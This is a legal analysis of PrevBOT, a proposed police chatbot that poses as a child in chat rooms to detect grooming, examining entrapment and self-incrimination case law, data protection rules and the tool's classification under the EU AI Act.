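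*Helme* became final in February 2026 and is very useful to the case for PrevBOT. If the robot enters a suspect chat room as a 13-year-old girl, waits for others to write and gives short, neutral answers, it is doing roughly what Marleen12 did.

It is less clear whether a robot may write first. The Court found nothing unlawful in an officer logging on and chatting with people by private message, so a simple "hi" might be acceptable. But it also relied on Helme having started every chat. The police could not rely on that point if a robot greeted forty users in turn, which would also look a lot like virtue testing. If the robot raised sex itself, offered pictures or coaxed a hesitant man into continuing, a conviction would probably not survive. In *Morari v. Moldova* (2016), the Court found incitement where the police had advertised for help in obtaining passports and an undercover agent then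 chased up the man who replied, promising him money.

Software has one advantage over an officer here, because its developers can instruct it not to mention sex first, and its complete log will record whether it did. But a chatbot also has to keep the conversation going, and a language model may do that with a playful reply or a curious question that a court would read as encouragement. Part I does not specify how the robot would compose its messages. Before anyone used it, the developers would have to test how often it led the conversation towards sex, as carefully as they tested its accuracy.

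The reason for entering the room is a bigger problem. The Estonian police had information about adults and young children on a named site, and a court later checked the file. PrevBOT, by contrast, can flag a room in which nobody has committed a crime. If that flag is the only ground for sending in the decoy, the suspicion comes entirely from the police's own software. A chat room for a mobile game is also the kind of mixed space that worried Pavli. It would be safer to treat the flag as a reason to look more closely, and to require evidence from outside the system, such as a child's report or material from an earlier case, before the robot poses as anyone.

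These rules concern trials. If the police only send a warning, there is normally no criminal charge, so Article 6 has little application, although Article 8 still applies. A PrevBOT used only for prevention would therefore avoid most of the law on entrapment.

### When a chat becomes an interrogation

A suspect has the right to remain silent, and the police may not use a trick to get around it. In *Allan v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a suspect had refused to answer questions in his police interviews, and the police had placed an informer in his cell to draw a confession out of him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 because the informer's persistent questioning amounted to an interrogation without the safeguards of one.

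A man in a chat room is much freer than a man in a cell, because he can leave and the police do not at first suspect him of anything. In *Bykov v. Russia* (2009), the Court found no breach of Article 6 where an acquaintance wearing a hidden transmitter had talked to a suspect who was at liberty and under no pressure. It did find a breach of Article 8 in the same operation, because Russian law had not properly regulated the recording. So a trial can be fair even when it uses evidence that the police obtained in breach of the right to privacy.

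Under these cases, an ordinary chat with PrevBOT is not an interrogation. The risk grows after the software has flagged someone and alerted an officer. If the robot then asks how old he really is, or whether he has met other girls from the chat room, it is questioning a suspect who does not know he is one. The Court did not decide in *Helme* how long this may continue, because the complaint was about entrapment and the Court did not rule on self-incrimination. The Estonian police had opened a separate case against the man behind the username on 17 November 2019, and the officer went on chatting with him on five later days.

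Intending to warn rather than prosecute helps the police only as long as they stick to it. The right to silence protects people against the use of their words in criminal proceedings, so a court would look at how the police got the words and what they did with them. Sunde writes that a police force cannot commit in advance to a preventive response, because signs of an actual crime may oblige it to investigate. This could happen often with PrevBOT. Norway's Penal Code punishes sexually offensive words to children under 16, so a man who has written such things to a supposed 13-year-old may already have committed an attempted offence by the time he gets his warning.

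The complaint link could also lead people to incriminate themselves. Someone who feels wrongly accused is likely to explain himself, perhaps by writing that he did send the messages but thought the recipient was 18. He would then be making a statement to the police about a possible crime before anyone had told him he could stay silent. The form should tell people they have this right, and the people who handle complaints should not pass the answers to investigators.

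### Everyone else in the room

Sunde writes that the police can use PrevBOT "in a targeted manner without encroaching on the fundamental rights of citizens". In a footnote, she acknowledges that PrevBOT processes the personal data of everyone in the chat room to target individuals, and refers readers to Part II for the data protection issues. Her first claim is hard to accept as it stands, because PrevBOT would interfere with the rights of many people in order to find a few. The defensible claim is that this interference is justified.

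Most of those people would be children, since the tool looks for rooms that children use. Data protection law covers their chats even if they use nicknames, because the Directive applies to anyone the police could identify, even indirectly. Datatilsynet warns that PrevBOT could intrude on victims and perpetrators, and on random people whose conversations it happens to analyse. It adds that minors have their own right to autonomy and a private life, which they can hardly exercise without some security online. One safeguard would be to delete the log of everyone the software has not flagged, within minutes if possible.

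The Directive is even stricter about sensitive data. Under Article 10, the police may process information about a person's sex life, or biometric data used to identify someone, only if this is strictly necessary and appropriate safeguards are in place. PrevBOT sorts conversations by whether they are sexual, and Sunde classifies the linguistic fingerprint as biometric data. Usefulness alone would not meet this standard, and the fingerprint search has not even been shown to be useful, because the evidence that it is accurate is weak.

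Because of Article 11, an officer has to decide on each warning. The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, as PrevBOT does when it estimates age. Sunde reasons that a warning may seriously affect its recipient, and that opening an investigation because of a fingerprint match may have an adverse legal effect. The software's output can therefore only support an officer's decision. National law may authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention, so parliament could in theory allow automatic warnings, though Sunde and Sunde do not propose this.

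An officer who clicks "send" on every alert would not satisfy Article 11 in substance. Sunde requires a meaningful human assessment that considers other available information. Officers can realistically make that assessment for sexualised speech, but it is much harder for age, which they cannot reliably judge from text. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice applied the parallel rule in the General Data Protection Regulation. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to deal with someone. By analogy, if officers routinely accept "88% adult" because they have no other evidence, a court might find that the decision was automated. To avoid this, the officer needs independent evidence of age, such as something the person has revealed about work or children,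 and permission to do nothing when there is none.

### From warnings to evidence

Datatilsynet cautions that approval for the research "may be of little value" if the police cannot lawfully use the result. A finding that a use of technology is ethical does not show that it is legal. The Strategic Group on Technology and Ethics includes a police chatbot among the worked cases in its guidelines, which Europol published in 2025. The group states that the cases have not had a legal review.

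More specifically, Datatilsynet worries that PrevBOT's purpose may expand. The project's stated aim is currently to prevent grooming, but the regulator expects pressure to let the tool collect evidence and pursue offenders as well as it is developed. It sees a danger that such honourable intentions will come to justify the means, and recommends that the project decide early which uses it considers unethical and try to rule them out during development.

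That advice is sensible but hard to follow. *Helme* has made decoy operations against groomers easier to defend in court, so a police force with a working PrevBOT would have good reason to use it for prosecutions. The police also have a duty to investigate, and few people would want an officer who has just read a man's account of abusing a real child to send him a warning and close the file. The developers could make the tool delete the chat once the officer has sent the warning. This would prevent the police from using the chat as evidence, but it would also destroy the record that an innocent recipient needs to contest the accusation.

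## How the EU AI Act would treat it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, permits "high-risk" uses on strict conditions, and for certain others only requires openness about the use of AI. Sunde used PrevBOT as the test case in her 2022 article on the Act in the *Bergen Journal of Criminal Law and Criminal Justice*, and Part II of *Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation* examines the same functions. Both analyse the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The law adopted in 2024 is stricter about predicting crime, and the Commission has since interpreted "biometric data" in a way that weakens part of Sunde's analysis. PrevBOT could probably still be lawful, provided that officers act on what people have written and not merely on the software's estimate of who they are.

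### One function for places, two for people

Sunde divides PrevBOT into three functions. One concerns places and finds the chat rooms where children are at risk. The other two concern people: one sorts participants by age and gender, and the other recognises former offenders by their writing.

The proposed AI Act classed each of PrevBOT's functions differently. It did not regulate predictions about places, so the search for risky chat rooms only had to comply with data protection law. Recognising offenders was biometric identification, which was high-risk. Sorting people by age and gender was possibly "biometric categorisation", which only required telling people about it, and the police were exempt from that requirement.

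Sunde warned against settling for the mildest risk class that fits. She argued that a chatbot the police use to single out possible offenders should obviously count as high-risk, even though the proposal mentioned chatbots only under the transparency duties. She therefore also tested the two functions aimed at people against three entries in the list of high-risk police uses. The first covered assessing the risk that someone will offend. The second covered predicting crimes by profiling, or by assessing someone's personality traits or past crimes. The third covered profiling while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. She found that the entries overlapped so much that it was hard to give each a distinct meaning.

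PrevBOT easily fitted the third entry. For the others, Sunde argued that a predicted age or identity does not indicate risk by itself. An adult in a chat room is not a danger merely for being an adult, and his false profile becomes significant only when the police also know that the room is risky and that he is seeking contact with children. The same applies to a released offender, whom the police must otherwise leave alone. PrevBOT's predictions might therefore fall outside the entries on predicting crime. She did not think this argument excluded them completely, because a fingerprint match concerns past crimes, and a false age may reveal a personality trait, the willingness to deceive children in order to reach them.

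Her argument is right about each estimate alone, but PrevBOT is meant to combine them, and the resulting flag is a judgment about risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI components that jointly influence a decision about an individual count as one system, so the estimates could not be classified separately. Having an officer make the final decision does not lower the risk class either.

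The draft also casts doubt on the mild treatment of the place-based function. The European Commission excludes tools that analyse locations from the high-risk category only if they do not profile individuals. Its example is a tool that rates the terrorism threat in a government district from intelligence reports and recent incidents. PrevBOT rates a room by estimating whether each participant is a child or an adult, so it would probably be high-risk from the first step. A tool that selected rooms by the number of earlier police reports about them might avoid this.

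### The dispute over predictive policing

In April 2022, the European Parliament's committees on the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) proposed banning the uses in the first two entries. They wrote that predictive policing "violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence" and carries a particular risk of discrimination. Fair Trials, an international NGO, had argued in 2021 that such systems reproduce discrimination by race, nationality and socio-economic status. The EU's data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, wanted a ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces and, for consistency, on large-scale remote identification online. Such a ban would have directly affected the search for linguistic fingerprints.

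Sunde replied that policing online is different. An officer in a park can see that a man of 45 is talking to a girl of 12. In a chat room, the officer often has only a user profile and some text, either of which may be false. She argued that software could give the police a rough estimate of age, and that a blanket ban would deny them this tool where children need someone to step in early. She accepted that there is much evidence of unfair results from automated systems, but said that critics mostly have physical policing in mind.

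This is a good reason not to copy rules for street policing uncritically. But its strength depends on how accurate the software is, and there is little evidence that it can tell teenagers from adults by their text. Online policing can also discriminate, since a program trained on native speakers could misjudge the age of someone who learned Norwegian as an adult. The objection about the presumption of innocence applies equally online.

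The committees asked for a broader ban than their reasons supported. A ban on all such assessments could also have stopped an officer from using software to help judge messages a suspect had already sent.

### What the Act bans

The article numbers have changed since Sunde wrote. The rule on real-time biometric identification by the police was Article 5(1)(d) in the proposed Act and is Article 5(1)(h) in the final Act. Article 5(1)(d) is now the ban on predicting crime.

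The new Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. According to the European Commission, this condition is met when there is already a reasonable suspicion against the person.

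The ban is much narrower than the one the committees wanted, but it requires more than Sunde's own safeguard. Showing that a room is risky does not satisfy the exception, which requires facts about a person's involvement in a crime. Those facts must also exist before the software is used to help assess them, whereas PrevBOT normally flags someone first and an officer looks for facts afterwards.

If a man writes sexual messages to PrevBOT after it has told him it is 13, he may already have committed an attempted offence. The log records his messages and the age he was given, so an officer would not need a prediction to send him a warning.

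Suppose PrevBOT only observes two people flirting, and neither has mentioned an age. The software estimates that one is 40 and the other 13. Without those estimates there is no sign of a crime, so a warning would rest almost entirely on profiling. This use comes close to the ban. If the younger one had written "I'm 12", the officer would have at least one fact that didn't come from profiling.

Silent observation is the safest design under the entrapment rules, but the AI Act favours a chat with the decoy because it gives the officer firmer facts.

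The police could answer that PrevBOT detects grooming already under way rather than predicting crime. The European Commission's draft guidelines give this some support. Their examples of high-risk profiling include a system that monitors online posts and flags users for possible extremist affiliation, based on their language and posting patterns. The Commission accepts that such a system predicts likely future behaviour, but lists it as high-risk, not banned. PrevBOT closely resembles that system, so it is probably high-risk too.

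Sunde describes the recipient of a warning as a "would-be offender", which implies prediction. To stay clear of the Act's ban, the police would do better to present PrevBOT as a tool for detecting crimes, but that would be a step towards the expansion of purpose that worries Datatilsynet.

### Is writing style biometric?

Sunde's classification of the two functions aimed at people depends on a person's way of writing being biometric data. The proposed Act defined biometric data as data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics which "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Sunde pointed out that this identification requirement made little sense for systems that only sort people into groups. The final definition, in Article 3(34), no longer includes the requirement.

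The wider definition seems to help her, since choosing words is a kind of behaviour, but the European Commission describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices also list keystroke patterns, such as typing rhythm, as biometric data. By contrast, under the 2026 draft, a system that infers emotions from typed text to define the tone of an article is not based on biometric data, even if it uses stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style.

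A linguistic fingerprint is a product of stylometry, so this seems to count against Sunde's premise. However, the example is about the tone of an article, not who wrote it. A court could reason that, whatever the software measures, comparing an unknown person with a database of convicted people creates the danger that the biometric rules are meant to control. The draft's distinction between text and body movements still seems the more natural reading. The draft is not binding, and as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

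For most of PrevBOT, the answer makes little difference:

| Function | If writing style is biometric | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risky rooms | High-risk, as profiling | High-risk, as profiling |
| Estimating age and gender | High-risk, as profiling | High-risk, as profiling |
| Recognising former offenders | High-risk, as profiling and as biometric identification | High-risk, as profiling only |

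Estimating age and gender would not count as high-risk biometric categorisation even on Sunde's premise, because the European Commission does not regard either as a sensitive characteristic. However, the Act bans systems that infer a person's sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data. PrevBOT should fall outside this ban because it recognises sexual talk from its content, but developers would run a serious risk of breaching the ban if they trained it to detect a sexual interest in children from writing style or typing rhythm.

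### Searching for former offenders

Whether a fingerprint is biometric matters for the fingerprint search. Article 5(1)(h) restricts real-time biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible spaces. The Act, like the proposal for it, defines these as physical places, so a chat room is not covered. If a fingerprint is biometric, the search would instead be high-risk identification, since the European Commission accepts that remote identification can take place "in the virtual space".

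Article 26(10) adds rules for identification that does not happen in real time. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person as part of an investigation, the police need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, which they must request within 48 hours of starting. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they already have verifiable facts linking that person to an offence. The article forbids untargeted searches. The European Commission gives, as one example, running facial recognition on everyone filmed at a demonstration without first having a suspect.

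PrevBOT's search looks a lot like that example, because it compares everyone in a room with every offender in the database. Sunde's requirement that the police first establish that the room is risky might not be enough. The Act allows a link to a "genuine and foreseeable threat" of an offence, and the police could argue that a risky room amounts to one, but the Commission expects the link to concern a specific person. A search limited to someone who had already sent sexual messages to the decoy would be much easier to defend.

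The Act also has an odd gap, because Article 26(10) does not apply to real-time identification and Article 5(1)(h) does not apply online. Read literally, the Act would let the police search a live chat without complying with either article, but they would have to comply with Article 26(10) if they ran the same search on the log the next day. Sunde criticised the proposed Act for treating physical and online spaces differently. She wanted countries to be able to authorise identification online as they could in the street, while the data protection bodies wanted to ban it in both. She also saw a problem with her own solution, because officers in a country that allowed online identification might act against people in a country that did not.

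If the fingerprint is biometric, at least two people must verify a match before the police act on it. Sunde complained that the proposed Act did not require them to be experts. Article 14(5) of the Act now requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to verify the match separately. National law can waive the two-person rule for the police if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

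Norway would be unwise to use that waiver. Sunde notes that nobody has shown that the characteristics people believe to be unique to a person really are. But if the Commission's view of text prevails, neither the two-person rule nor Article 26(10) would apply, and the least proven part of PrevBOT would lose the safeguards written for this kind of search. Norway could still require the second check by statute.

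### The duties that remain

High-risk status would still impose useful requirements. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but the developers would have to replace the "acceptable level of certainty" in Part I with actual figures. The police would have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people significantly affected by a decision could ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The readable rules of a Tsetlin machine would make that role easier to explain.

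Under Article 50, AI systems that talk to people must normally disclose that they are AI. The final Act keeps the draft's exemption for the police, but it covers only systems "authorised by law" to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, and it now requires safeguards for other people's rights. The weak legal basis in Norway is therefore a problem here too, because the exemption may not apply without a clearer one, and PrevBOT would be useless as a decoy if it had to disclose that it is a chatbot.

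*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, which matters if anyone asks the decoy for pictures. Its preamble leaves room for authorities that generate such material under domestic legal powers to prevent, detect or investigate crime. PrevBOT's design does not require it to generate such material.

### When the rules apply, and whether they bind Norway

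The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply to standalone systems such as PrevBOT from 2 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend the bans, and that the transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026. Until December 2027, a police force in the EU could therefore use a tool like PrevBOT without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as it did not break the bans and complied with other law.

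The Act does not cover research and development before a system goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It would therefore apply to a trial of PrevBOT in a live chat room, but not to training the system on old case files.

The Act does not apply automatically in Norway. It must first become part of the agreement on the European Economic Area, which extends much EU law to Norway, and then part of Norwegian law. It is unclear whether Norway has completed both steps. Sweden and Finland, for which Sunde and Sunde also wanted versions of the tool, are EU members, so the Act already binds them.
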